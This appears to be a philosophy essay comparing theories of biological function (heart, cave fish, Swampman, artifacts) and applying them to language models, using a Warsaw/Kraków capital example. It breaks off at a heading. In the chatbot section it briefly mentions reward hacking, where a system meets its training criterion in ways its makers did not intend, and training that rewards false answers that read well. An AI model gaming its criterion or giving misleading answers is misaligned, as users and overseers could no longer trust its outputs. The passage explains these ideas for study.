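# Functional explanation in biology and in AI systems: what carries over and what does not

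## What a functional explanation claims

A functional explanation says why something is there, or what it contributes, by naming an end that it serves. Biologists give such explanations all the time: kidneys remove waste from the blood, haemoglobin carries oxygen to the tissues, bees huddle together to keep warm. Engineers give them for cameras and windscreen wipers, and researchers now give them for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, both for whole systems ("this chatbot is for answering questions") and for parts inside them. The practice is old in biology, and philosophers have long argued about what justifies it. AI adds a further complication, because the people who build a system intend one thing, the process that shapes it may reward another, and the finished system may behave in a way that matches neither.

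### The heart and its sound

Discussions of function usually start with the heart. William Harvey wrote in 1616 that its chief function was to pump blood through the arteries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists his sentence first among its examples of purposive talk in biology. Every beating heart also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping counts as its function. According to Cummins's *Functional analysis*, the philosopher Carl Hempel refused for this reason to treat "function" as another word for "effect".

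An effect can be useful without being a function. Noses hold up spectacles, but nobody thinks that is what noses are for. Heart sounds are also useful, because doctors listen to them. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson raises the case of a patient whose doctor hears something wrong in the heartbeat and treats it in time. The sound is then part of the reason that heart is still there, but it would be odd to conclude that this one heart has acquired the function of making a noise.

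Someone who says that the function of the heart is to pump blood may be explaining why animals have hearts, describing what the heart now contributes to how the body works, or setting a standard that the heart can fail to meet. Garson's example of such a failure is a kidney with glomerulonephritis, a swelling of the tiny filters that clean the blood. The kidney filters badly or not at all, but filtering is still its function, which is why a doctor calls it diseased and does not conclude that it is a different kind of organ.

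Explaining why a trait exists, identifying what it contributes now, and setting a standard for how it should work are separate jobs, though they often go together and are easily mistaken for one. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, an example Tugby's *Teleology* takes from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. Digging is plainly something the flippers contribute now, whether or not it helps explain why turtles came to have them. The standard still applies to a diseased kidney that no longer makes its contribution.

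Not everyone accepts that there is a fact about which of a part's effects is its function. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Cummins answers the problem of heart sounds by making functions relative to the capacity a researcher wants to explain. The heart is a pump in an explanation of circulation and a noise-maker in an explanation of the noises a body makes. This fits how physiologists analyze a system, but it gives up the standard needed to say that a heart or a chatbot has gone wrong.

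### "How did this come about?" and "What is this for?"

When we ask how something came about, we are asking for its causes. For a river, these are rainfall, rock and slope, and once they are given, nothing remains to explain. Zerella points out in *Teleological Explanations* that we can say a river has the goal of reaching the sea, but only as a figure of speech, because the water did not cut the channel out of a desire to get there. For the heart, the causes would include genes, cells and the folding of tissue in the embryo, and an account of them could be complete without mentioning what the heart is for.

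The question "What is this for?", asked about a heart, is about something the heart will do. A heart must exist before it can pump, so the pumping comes too late to have produced it. If pumping nevertheless explains why the heart is there, an effect seems to bring about its own cause.

We can explain a human action by its purpose without supposing that the future causes the present. A person who exercises for the sake of health is moved by her present thought of health, together with her other beliefs and desires. Similarly, a car has windscreen wipers because a manufacturer foresaw rain and wanted a clear windscreen, and a camera malfunctions when it cannot do what its manufacturer made it for. The manufacturer's intention both explains why a part is there and sets the standard for whether it works. The heart has no manufacturer, unless one brings in a divine one. Thomas Aquinas did so,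 arguing that things without a mind reach their ends because someone with a mind directs them, as an archer directs an arrow. William Paley argued similarly in 1802. Immanuel Kant kept the link between purpose and a planning mind but denied that it could explain anything in natural science, and he treated talk of purpose only as a guide to research. The biologist Ernst Mayr later listed what made his colleagues uneasy about such talk, including its suggestion of causes in the future and of minds where there are none.

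Tugby thinks the worry that function statements report future causes rests on a misunderstanding. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and in that case there is no future cutting to be a cause. This shows that a function statement does not report a future cause, but it leaves open how a mere possibility can help explain why something exists now. Tugby acknowledges that hard questions remain about what it is for a thing to be directed at an end.

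Natural selection can explain a trait by its effects without appealing to a planner or a future cause. When the ethologist Konrad Lorenz asked what a cat has sharp, curved claws for, and answered "to catch mice with", he meant that cats have such claws today because catching mice helped earlier cats with them to survive and breed. Similarly, the pumping of ancestral hearts helped their owners to live and reproduce, and the thumping did not. Zerella still finds a gap, because his heart is for pumping his own blood, while the explanation from selection concerns other hearts that pumped other blood long ago. One can reply that the statement is about hearts as a kind, whose general job is to pump, but Zerella notes that kinds are abstract and abstractions do not cause anything. How much the gap matters depends on which theory of function one holds.

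### How a neural network comes to exist

An AI system does have makers, so half of the old puzzle does not arise for it. But they do not build it part by part, as people build cameras.

Most current AI systems rest on a neural network. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes such networks, from one vantage point, as nothing more than parametrised functions of their data, written f<sub>θ</sub>(x). "Function" here means a mathematical rule that turns an input x into an output, and implies nothing about purpose. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. According to *On the opacity of deep neural networks* (2024), present language and vision models have millions or billions of them. Engineers choose the network's general layout and the data, but training sets the individual weights.

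Training needs a number to improve, the training criterion. It is either a loss, which should go down, or a reward, which should go up. For a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the first and longest stage is pre-training on text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the procedure. The network receives a stretch of text with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The actual token is then compared with the forecast. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual token:

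loss = −ln p(actual next token)

Suppose the text is "The capital of Poland is" and the next word is "Warsaw". A network that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of about 0.5, and one that gives it 0.05 has a loss of about 3.

Gradient descent is the method that turns this number into a change in the network. For each weight it computes a slope: how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It then moves the weight a small step the other way,

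new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

so that with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0.78. All the weights move at once, after each small batch of text, an enormous number of times. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Had the text said "Kraków", the same arithmetic would have pushed the weights towards "Kraków".

Developers usually then train the model with reinforcement learning, in which they reward whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version Williams describes, reviewers compare two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In other versions, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.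 Developers may also add guardrails, which are explicit restrictions on what the system may produce. A company then puts the network into a product, and its weights usually do not change while people use it.

### Three candidates for what a chatbot is for

Suppose a company trains a network to predict text, then sells it unchanged as a chatbot that answers questions. What is the chatbot for?

The "function" of a language model that answers questions could mean three things. The first is its intended function, what designers, deployers or users want it to do, which is to answer questions correctly. The second is what training selected for, which is producing likely continuations of text. The third is its learned disposition, what the trained model tends to do, including in circumstances that never arose in training.

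The likely continuation of a factual question is very often the right answer, so we rarely need to choose whether a chatbot's function is to answer questions or to predict what people write. Williams describes a case in which the choice matters. Suppose that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and nobody retrains the model. Asked for the capital, the chatbot answers "Warsaw". This response fails as an answer to the question but succeeds as a prediction of what people write, since most people still write "Warsaw". The learned disposition alone gives no basis for calling the response right or wrong, because answering "Warsaw" is simply what this network does.

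The two standards can also diverge the other way. Williams considers a prompt that calls for text in the style of someone who knows little geography. The most likely continuation may be a wrong capital, in which case a network that gave the right one would be predicting badly. The standards can also diverge without any change in the world. Williams thinks it likely that "Australia" appears in text more often with "Sydney" than with Canberra, the actual capital.

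Accounts differ on what determines a system's task or function. Williams looks to the training history, so a network with only pre-training has the task of predicting text, however its owners market it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract on what the internal states of AI systems represent, holds instead that a chatbot people deploy to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained on next-token prediction. The Warsaw answer is a success on the first view and a failure on the second, though neither view is mistaken about the facts of the case.

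Human feedback narrows the distance, but how much is debatable. Williams argues that once reviewers mark answers down for being false, falsehood becomes a cause of the change in the weights, and producing true answers can become part of the system's task. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) more cautiously describes this stage as training a model to produce what human annotators prefer, and holds that language models are not inherently concerned with truth. The two descriptions agree when reviewers can tell true answers from false ones. When reviewers can't, a false answer that reads well gets the higher score, and training selects for something that neither the company nor its customers wanted.

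The learned disposition has its own problem as a candidate for a system's function. A system always does what it does, so its present behaviour alone can never show that anything has gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same consequence for hearts. If a function is only a present contribution, a heart that cannot keep blood moving because of a hole in its dividing wall lacks that function rather than failing at it. This may be harmless for an engineer who wants to know how a network works, but a customer who gets a wrong answer needs an account of function that can count it as a failure.

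The choice matters because it determines what to call a bad output, and so what to do about it. Suppose a chatbot says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If it said Canberra until engineers compressed its weights to save memory, then something has broken, and restoring the old weights will fix it. But if the network came straight from pre-training on text in which "Sydney" is the more common continuation, nothing has broken. The network is doing what it was trained to do, and more training of the same kind would only reinforce the error. The mistake is in the design, because someone assumed that predicting text was good enough for answering questions. The answer fails by the makers' standard but succeeds by the standard of training, as in reward hacking, where a system scores well on its criterion in a way its makers did not intend. If a tester labels both cases "malfunction", the engineers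 will look for damage that the pre-trained network does not have.

Good outputs need the same scrutiny, because some succeed by luck. A fitted action succeeds because some process matched it to its circumstances. If developers retrain a chatbot on the news of the move to Kraków, its answer "Kraków" is a fitted action. An older model might give the same answer once in a hundred tries, because chatbots commonly choose each word partly at random, using probabilities they have computed. That answer would be correct but unfitted. *Lifeworld Analysis*, a work on computational models of agents and their surroundings, argues that one can tell whether a pattern of behaviour is adaptive only if one knows the agent's environment. To tell whether an action is fitted, one also needs to know how the behaviour came to suit that environment.

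## Choosing among the biological theories of function

The chatbot that answers "Warsaw" fails on one account of what gives it its function and succeeds on another. Philosophers of biology have had the same argument about hearts, claws and kidneys, and have produced at least eight theories. The theories differ mainly over whether a trait's function depends on history. On some, it depends on what earlier traits of its kind did, and on others, it depends on what the trait does, or would do, now.

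All of the theories can say that a healthy heart is for pumping blood, so telling them apart takes harder cases. One is a heart so diseased that it cannot pump at all. Another is a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a sugar its ancestors could not use, which Dong and Piccinini use as an objection to historical theories in *Rethinking Biological Functions*. A third is the cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii*, which has a rudimentary cyst where its ancestors had eyes. Biologists call such a leftover, which has long since stopped doing its old job, a vestige. The last is Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imaginary molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person, formed by pure chance. Swampman has something in his chest that looks like a heart and pumps blood, but he has no ancestors.

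### What earlier traits did

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition that was meant to cover windscreen wipers and hearts alike. As Garson reports it, the function of X is Z when

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Under this definition, an effect can explain its own cause without mystery. A thing does something, and because it does, that thing or more things like it continue to exist and to do it. The definition also separates functions from lucky benefits, such as the usefulness of heart sounds to doctors.

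Too many things have functions if a thing's function is whatever effect explains why it is still there. Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks a noxious chemical. Anyone who comes close enough to mend the hose passes out, so the leak persists because it knocks people out, but nobody would call that its function. Boorse's more realistic example was obesity, which can make a person sedentary and so keep the person obese. It would be bizarre to conclude that the function of obesity is to make people sedentary.

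Most philosophers concluded that a function requires selection, although Boorse had considered and rejected this requirement. On the selected effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection, or some comparable process, favoured traits of that kind. Selection requires some variants to do better than others. The leak in Boorse's example therefore has no function on this theory, because it was not favoured over other leaks for incapacitating scientists.

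Karen Neander (1983) and Ruth Millikan (1984) usually get the credit for this theory. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that Goblot, a forgotten French philosopher, had reached an early version of it by 1900. Goblot noticed that a blood cell binds oxygen, carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, but that physiologists call only the binding of oxygen a function. He reasoned that only binding oxygen helps to explain why such cells exist, and he saw that natural selection could make this true without any intelligence.

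One of Neander's arguments for the selected effects theory comes from physiology. No two bodies are alike, and physiologists cannot describe each one separately, so they describe a body in which every part functions normally. To do this, they need a notion of normal functioning from which a sick body can depart. According to Garson's *How to be a function pluralist*, Neander holds that selection is a very good way to make sense of that notion, perhaps the best. If she is right, physiologists rely on selected effects even when they never mention evolution.

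An old objection is that William Harvey discovered the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so Harvey cannot have been referring to natural selection. Neander replies that she is analysing what modern biologists mean by "function". This only partly answers the objection, because many modern biologists also use the word with no thought of the past. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen listed the survival value of a behaviour and its evolution as separate questions, and by "function" he meant survival value.

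Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, has a better answer. She is not describing what anyone has in mind. Hers is a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H<sub>2</sub>O, and it is no objection to the chemist that people recognised water long before they knew any chemistry. What she defines is a *proper function*. Roughly, an item has F as a proper function if one of two things is true of it:

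- It is a reproduction (a copy, say, or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that performed F, partly because they had the properties it has inherited, and it exists because they performed F.
- It is the product of some device that has F as its own proper function, and that normally gets F done by producing items like this one.

Hearts get their function through reproduction, since genes for hearts spread because earlier hearts pumped. A thing that instead gets its function from whatever produced it has a *derived* proper function. Such a thing can have a function even if nothing like it existed before and it has never worked. For example, a device built on an entirely new principle may be a can opener even if it never opens a can.

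Millikan looks to history mainly to account for defective items. A diseased heart is supposed to pump because it descends from hearts that pumped. Its resemblance to working hearts cannot give it that function, just as resembling an oar does not make a piece of driftwood an oar, even a bad one. In a more recent restatement of the selected effects theory, Garson says that a trait's history determines whether it has a function, while its present state determines whether it can perform that function. This explains how a trait can have a function it cannot perform.

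History also determines which circumstances count when we judge whether a trait is defective. A mouse runs from a cat, but not under water or after swallowing cyanide, and we would not call its escape behaviour defective for that reason. We naturally say that mice run away "under normal conditions". Millikan takes these to be the conditions in which mice found themselves when running away actually helped them to survive. She rejects average conditions because, if every mouse but one were thrown into outer space, a vacuum would count as normal for the remaining mouse. She also rejects the conditions in which mice do best, because those include a world without cats. She capitalises "Normal" to mark her technical sense. Normal conditions need not be common, since the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg even though most sperm never meet one.

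Taken literally, the historical definitions imply that the cave fish's cyst is for seeing and is failing at it. The cyst descends from eyes that helped earlier fish to survive, and the success of those eyes is part of any complete explanation of why the cyst exists. Peter Godfrey-Smith (1994) avoided this problem by defining a trait's function as the effect for which selection has recently been maintaining it, whatever first made it spread. His definition also accommodates traits whose functions change. Plants of the genus *Dalechampia* probably first secreted resin as a defence against herbivores, and the resin later became a reward for pollinators.

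Godfrey-Smith left open what counts as recent, but Paul Griffiths had offered a measure in 1992. His measure is how long a useless trait would last before it began to shrink, given the mutation rate in the relevant genes and the size of the population. If a trait has contributed nothing to fitness over the last period of that length, it is a vestige.

### What a trait does now

Robert Cummins (1975) thought that function statements help explain how a system exercises a complicated capacity, and that most earlier philosophers were wrong to read them as explaining why a trait exists. In the kind of explanation he describes, a researcher breaks the system's capacity down into simpler capacities of its parts and shows how the parts' organisation produces it. A part's function is the capacity it contributes in such an analysis. The explanation is more interesting when the system's capacity is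 complex and the parts' capacities are simple.

Critics complain that almost anything can have a function on this definition. Clouds have the function of making rain in an analysis of how soil stays moist enough for plants, and the appendix has the function of keeping people vulnerable to appendicitis in an analysis of that disease. Garson replies that Cummins was describing a method, not marking off a special class of objects. Conceptual analysis likewise applies to every concept, and that doesn't make it too permissive. This defence seems right, but accepting it means granting Millikan's point that clouds can function as rain-makers in the water cycle without being *for* anything.

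The diseased heart is a more serious problem. If an item's function is what it currently contributes, a heart too diseased to pump no longer has the function of pumping, so it can't be malfunctioning. Dong and Piccinini welcome a recent attempt to solve this, which counts an item as malfunctioning when it does not play the role that similar items play in similar systems. This standard doesn't depend on history, but it requires deciding which items are similar and in what respects, and the driftwood example shows the risk of relying on resemblance to decide.

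Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, also give a forward-looking theory, but they tie functions to survival, not to a researcher's interests. On their propensity theory, a trait has a biological function when it gives its owner a propensity that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat. They model function on fitness, which is a disposition to survive, as fragility is a disposition to break. A fragile glass may never break, and a fit creature may not survive. This answers the critics of Darwin who complained that "the survival of the fittest" is empty because the fittest are simply whichever creatures survived. A function is likewise a disposition, so a bee's sting has a function even though most bees never use theirs.

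Bigelow and Pargetter also argue that only a forward-looking theory lets functions explain anything. They say that if having a function is just having contributed to survival, then it is circular to claim that a trait survived because of its function. This argument is weaker than it looks, because "Zebras have stripes because stripes protected earlier zebras from biting flies" is an ordinary causal claim that could turn out to be false. However, a historical theorist cannot cite a function to explain a trait's first success, and Bigelow and Pargetter are right that their own theory permits this.

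Bigelow and Pargetter admit that heart sounds are awkward for their theory. Because the sounds now help doctors to save patients, the theory implies that they have the function of alerting doctors. Bigelow and Pargetter reply that the sound is an automatic by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not any doctor listened. So although it helps the patient survive, it does not contribute to its own survival. They suggest that a more careful formulation might exclude such cases, but they do not provide one.

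Their phrase "natural habitat" causes more trouble. The theory needs it because an unusual environment can make a harmful trait useful for a while without giving it a new function. But an animal may not be in its natural habitat now, and an obvious candidate for that habitat is the one in which its kind flourished in the past. As Garson points out, this brings a supposedly forward-looking theory very close to a historical one. Denis Walsh proposed instead that traits have functions only relative to a stated selective environment, past or present. In either case, the diseased heart remains a problem. A heart that cannot pump gives its owner no propensity to survive, so under the definition as it stands, it has no function and therefore cannot malfunction.

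### What keeps an organism going

Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, start from the whole organism rather than its parts. A cell has to take in energy and use it to repair itself, and it usually dies if cut at an arbitrary point, whereas a rock holds together without doing any work and can be split into two smaller rocks. Christensen and Bickhard call a system autonomous if it helps create the conditions it needs to exist. On their organisational account, a process serves a function when it contributes to the system's autonomy.

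Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno (2009) developed a version based on organisational closure. Dong and Piccinini summarise this as mutual dependence, in which each part helps to sustain the organisation of the whole, which in turn sustains the part. For example, the heart circulates oxygen and nutrients through the body, including to the heart itself. A part malfunctions when it does not help to sustain the organisation as it should.

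Starting from the organism has one attraction in that it allows for degrees of failure. On the selected effects theory, mild short-sightedness and total heart failure both just count as failures to do what selection favoured. Christensen and Bickhard want to measure a dysfunction by how far it narrows the range of circumstances in which the animal can live. A stopped heart kills in almost any circumstances, while a short-sighted monkey may find less fruit and misread others' intentions but still do well enough if it has sharp hearing and powerful allies.

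The standard worry is that too many things maintain themselves. The heat of a candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, but Garson says the parts of candle flames and hurricanes plainly have no functions. Christensen and Bickhard distinguish a cell from simple feedback, such as the howl of a loudspeaker system, because the cell has machinery that converts energy into useful forms and responds flexibly to disturbances. They still count many things as autonomous systems, including cities. Reproduction raises the opposite worry, that the theory recognizes too few functions, because producing offspring does little to maintain the parent. They respond by treating the species as an autonomous system too, one that reproduction holds together.

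Boorse's own theory, set out in the 1970s, drew on cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. On this view, a system has a goal if its parts compensate for one another so that it can reach or hold some state despite disturbances. In Garson's example, the share of water in the blood stays at around 90 per cent because the muscles release more water when the share falls and the kidneys remove more when it rises. A part's function is its contribution to such a goal, and an organism's highest goals are survival and reproduction. The usual objection is that this definition also covers a ball in a bowl, which reaches the same resting place from many starting points. Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the ball by requiring that the controlling factors can vary independently.

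Dong and Piccinini defend a newer form of goal contribution, in which the goals are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to one of these goals. Requiring the contribution to be regular excludes flukes. If a headache sends someone out to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office, the headache saves her life, but avoiding bombs is not a function of headaches. A trait malfunctions when it does not perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Digestion that slows down during hard exercise is not malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood more.

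Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, so a regular contribution cannot be one that most tokens of the type make. The account therefore depends heavily on what rate counts as "appropriate". Its defenders can perhaps say that this is whatever rate a population needs to continue, since they describe biological goals as the ones that populations must pursue to go on existing. That would keep history out of the definition, but it would make the function of one animal's trait depend on facts about many other animals.

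### The four cases compared

The table applies each definition as it stands. The entries for the bacterium concern digesting the new sugar, those for the cave fish concern seeing, and those for Swampman concern pumping blood.

| Theory | Heart too diseased to pump | New mutation | Cave fish's cyst | Swampman's heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's definition | Has the function if "X" means hearts in general, not if it means this heart | No function at first; has one once digestion keeps the cell alive | No function | No function at first; has one once pumping keeps Swampman alive |
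| Proper functions | Malfunctions | No function in the first cell; has one in descendants that exist because of it | Still for seeing, unless only recent history counts | No function |
| Selected effects | Malfunctions | No function until selection has favoured it | Still for seeing, unless only recent history counts | No function |
| Recent selection | Malfunctions | No function until selection has favoured it | No function | No function |
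| Causal role | No function, so no malfunction | Has a function at once | No function | Has a function |
| Propensity to survive | No function, so no malfunction | Has a function at once | No function | Has a function |
| Organisational account | Malfunctions, because the organism cannot maintain itself | Has a function at once | No function | Has a function |
| Boorse's goal contribution | Falls short of what hearts of its kind usually contribute | Contributes at once, but is not yet usual for its kind | No function | Has a function, if Swampman counts as one of our kind |
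| Regular contribution to goals | Malfunctions | Has a function at once | No function | Has a function, if the thing in its chest counts as a heart |

Nobody defends the claim that the cyst is for seeing, which is a good reason to prefer theories based on recent selection to the unrestricted versions. The theories differ more deeply over Swampman. Bigelow and Pargetter consider a similar case, a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. On a historical theory, nothing in that world has a function, which they find hard to believe. Christensen and Bickhard draw a stronger conclusion from Millikan's accidental double. They argue that if two bodies can be causally identical although only one has functions, then having a function makes no causal difference.

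Millikan accepts that the double has no functions, and compares it to fool's gold. We recognise functional things by their complexity and by how well they serve survival, just as we recognise acid because it turns litmus paper red. But turning litmus red is only a sign of acidity, and in the actual world nothing remotely as complex as a person has ever lacked the right history. A historical theorist can respond to the objection that functions are causally idle by pointing to other historical properties. Being an igneous rock, one of Garson's examples, depends entirely on how the rock formed, and geologists have good use for the concept. Christensen and Bickhard have a real objection only if functions are supposed to explain what a heart will do next, rather than why there are hearts.

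The example becomes more revealing if Swampman duplicates a patient whose heart has failed. For Millikan, Swampman's heart is not malfunctioning, because nothing in his past sets a standard for it. On the organisational account it is malfunctioning, because he will soon die of it. A doctor who came across Swampman would side with the organisational account and start treatment. But Bigelow and Pargetter themselves warn that arguing from examples can decay into "the dull thud of conflicting intuitions", so the doctor's reaction should not count for much.

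### Whether functions need selection at all

New mutations are harder to dismiss than Swampman because they actually occur. Dong and Piccinini find it absurd that a trait already keeping a bacterium alive would have no function until several generations later. They conclude that functions do not require selection, and that a trait's present contributions to an organism's goals can determine both its function and what counts as malfunction.

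Goblot's distinction between serving an end and being there for that end suggests a reply. In Garson's account of Goblot, a useful variation that has just appeared is there by accident. Its usefulness explains its presence only once selection has spread it through the species because it is useful. A historical theorist can therefore accept that the bacterium's new trait is useful from the first day, but deny that digesting sugar explains why the first cell has it. The denial is correct, because the first cell has the trait through a random mutation. Garson adds that no rival theory claims to explain why a trait exists, except perhaps the organisational theory.

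The reply is less convincing about malfunction. Suppose the new enzyme stops working in that first cell and the cell starves. We would naturally say that the enzyme has malfunctioned, but on the selected effects theory it had no function to perform. Christensen and Bickhard go further and argue that the theory is inconsistent. Selection favours traits because they are useful, they say, and "useful" is already a normative word, so selection cannot be the source of norms. I think the historical theorist can answer this, because "normative" has two meanings. Garson uses it only to mean that a trait can fail to perform its function. Being useful does not imply this, since rain is useful to a farmer but a cloud that produces no rain is not defective.

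Christensen and Bickhard also raise an objection based on traits that have many effects. Testosterone triggers different processes in different cells, and if one of these disappeared, the body would probably go on producing about as much testosterone as before, so it is doubtful that selection favoured testosterone for that particular effect. Millikan later suggested that an effect counts as a function if selection favoured some *other* part for making use of it. But that part may have many uses too, which raises the same doubt about it. Christensen and Bickhard ask whether pumping blood is a function of the calf muscles. Moving the legs helps circulation, and sitting still on a long flight can lead to clots, but it is far from clear that selection shaped the muscles for this effect.

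Some historical theorists have dropped the requirement of selection. David Buller distinguishes a strong theory, which requires that selection favoured the trait over alternatives, from a weak one, which requires only that the trait helped its bearers to survive and so to reproduce it. Garson illustrates the difference with a gene variant that spreads through a small population by chance until every member has it. The environment then changes so that nobody could survive without it. A generation later, the variant is there partly because of what it does, but it was never selected over an alternative, so it has a function only on the weak theory. Garson keeps the selection requirement but extends selection to things that persist without reproducing.

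The dispute over explaining a trait's presence is therefore separate from the dispute over malfunction. Explaining a trait's presence by its effects requires some history, but Buller's weak theory allows such explanations without selection between rivals. A standard for malfunction doesn't require history if we take it from the needs of the organism or from what other members of its type contribute.

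### Different questions, different concepts

Garson accepts more than one theory of function because biologists ask different questions when they use the word. Tim Caro and colleagues used it in the selected effects sense when they argued in 2014 that the function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies such as tsetse flies. They wanted to know why zebras have stripes, so they gathered historical data on where the flies had lived. Kathleen Prudic and colleagues used the word in the causal role sense when they studied the eyespots on butterfly wings. They wanted to show how eyespots help butterflies now, by drawing predators' attacks away from vital organs.

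Garson defends within-discipline pluralism, the view that biologists in every field use both the selected-effects and causal-role concepts of function. He rejects what he calls between-discipline pluralism, which several philosophers have proposed and which assigns selected effects to evolutionary biology and causal roles to physiology and genetics. His reasons include Neander's argument that physiologists need a notion of normal functioning, and the fact that selection in a broad sense also operates within a single lifetime. The kind of evidence biologists gather doesn't show which concept they are using either. Prudic, for example, might believe that functions are selected effects and think that watching living butterflies is the easiest way to find them.

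Confusing the concepts has had consequences outside philosophy. In 2012 the ENCODE consortium, a large project to catalogue the working elements of human DNA, announced that over 80 per cent of the genome is functional. Most biologists had thought the bulk of it was junk. Critics replied that the consortium used "function" far too liberally, or conflated selected effects with causal roles. Scientists from the project later defended it by arguing that molecular biology needs both concepts, which is also Garson's position. But if there are two concepts, "80 per cent of the genome is functional" could mean either that this DNA does something or that it is there because of what it does, and the first can be true without the second.

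Garson's test for which concept of function someone is using is whether the statement is meant to explain why the trait exists and whether it allows for the trait to fail. If both are true, the speaker is committed to selected effects, and otherwise to causal roles. Many statements will remain ambiguous. The test is also controversial because it assumes that only selection can account for both features, which Dong and Piccinini would dispute at least for failure.

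For someone who has to choose a theory, it is better to begin with the question than with the word "function".

The selected effects theory, in the version that counts only recent selection, is the one to use for the question "Why is it there?" The answer will usually be only part of the explanation, and it need not explain why every member of a species has the trait. For example, about one male ruff in a hundred is a "faeder", which resembles a female, and selection may keep faeders at that low frequency. If a trait has only just arisen, the right answer is that it arose by chance. If selection had no competing variants to act on, Buller's weak theory is the natural substitute.

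Causal roles are enough to answer the question "How does it work?" One has to say which capacity of the system needs explaining and then find out what the part contributes to it. The part's history may suggest where to look, but the analysis can succeed without it.

The question "Is it failing?" is harder to answer, because what the part does now cannot be the standard for what it should do. If the part has a history of selection, one should find out what earlier parts of its kind did that kept the kind going, and then check whether this part is in Normal conditions. If it cannot do that job even in Normal conditions, it is malfunctioning; outside them, the fault may lie in the circumstances, as with the mouse under water. If the part has no such history, as with the new enzyme, one can use the organism's own needs as the standard, following the organisational or the goal-contribution account.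 One should then say so, because a defender of selected effects would not call the result a malfunction. The organisational account is also the one to use for judging how much a failure matters. A causal analysis can locate the damaged valve in a failing heart, but calling it damaged requires one of these other standards.

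## Stating what a designed system is for

A windscreen wiper that stops moving is broken, because its makers meant it to clear rain from the glass. Philosophers call a thing that people make for a purpose an artifact. That purpose seems to supply the standard for judging whether the artifact works, whereas biologists have to look for such a standard in a trait's history or an organism's needs. AI systems are artifacts too, but asking their makers what they are for is not enough, because makers sometimes build things that cannot work, and users find purposes that no maker thought of.

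### What the maker meant it to do

Karen Neander explains the function of hearts by natural selection, but she thinks that artifacts need no such history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artifacts, she holds that a thing has a function as soon as a designer believes or hopes it will have some effect and selects it for that purpose. Someone who knocks in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel the function of a hammer. John Searle takes a similar view, and adds that some functions hardly depend on an object's physical structure. Gold ingots and bitcoin can both serve as money because people collectively accept them as money.

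This view works best for inventions. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of Otto Gideon Sundback's zipper. The first zipper was for joining two edges of clothing, even though no earlier zipper's success could explain why it existed. If the first prototype had jammed every time, Sundback could still have said what it was for and that it didn't work yet. The selected effects theory can't account for this function, because the prototype has no history of selection. Neither can the causal role theory, because a jammed zipper contributes nothing to fastening the clothing.

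Some products could never do what they are for. People wear the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, as protection against the evil eye, which does not exist. Beth Preston calls such functions phantom functions. Another of her examples is the bug zapper, which people buy to reduce the number of mosquitoes around them but which may increase it. An AI product could easily have a phantom function too. Suppose a company sells software for judging from a video of someone's face whether she is honest, but faces carry no reliable sign of honesty. More engineering would not make the software work. Customers could still complain that it doesn't do what it is for, and that complaint makes sense only if the software has a function.

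De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, thinks a designer's intention alone is not enough to give a thing a function. If a mad designer sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks, the result is not a spacecraft, because matchsticks could never compose one. De Ridder therefore asks for evidence that normal examples of a thing can do the job. Artiga has the opposite intuition about a similar case. When Ali Razeghi claimed in 2013 to have invented a time machine, newspapers doubted that it could work, but they generally did not doubt that he had built a machine for time travel.

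I think both reactions are partly right, because what a maker intended differs from what a buyer can rely on. The honesty software has an intended function but fails to perform it, and the company's intention is no evidence that the product can.

New uses are harder for the intention view to explain. People intentionally stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a defender of the view has to explain why a chair is for sitting on any more than for standing on. De Ridder makes the same point with an electric guitar, which a rock star may rationally use to smash loudspeakers even though that isn't what guitars are for. Because the view appeals only to intentions, the defender has to find a difference between the intentions themselves.

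Artifacts may also have functions that nobody intends. A totem pole can strengthen a group's sense of identity even if nobody in the group means it to, and Artiga counts this as a function. Someone who thinks a maker's intentions settle an artifact's function could reply that this is only a useful effect, like the heart sound that helps a doctor. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the view that intentions settle function "fatally flawed".

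### Intention and copying

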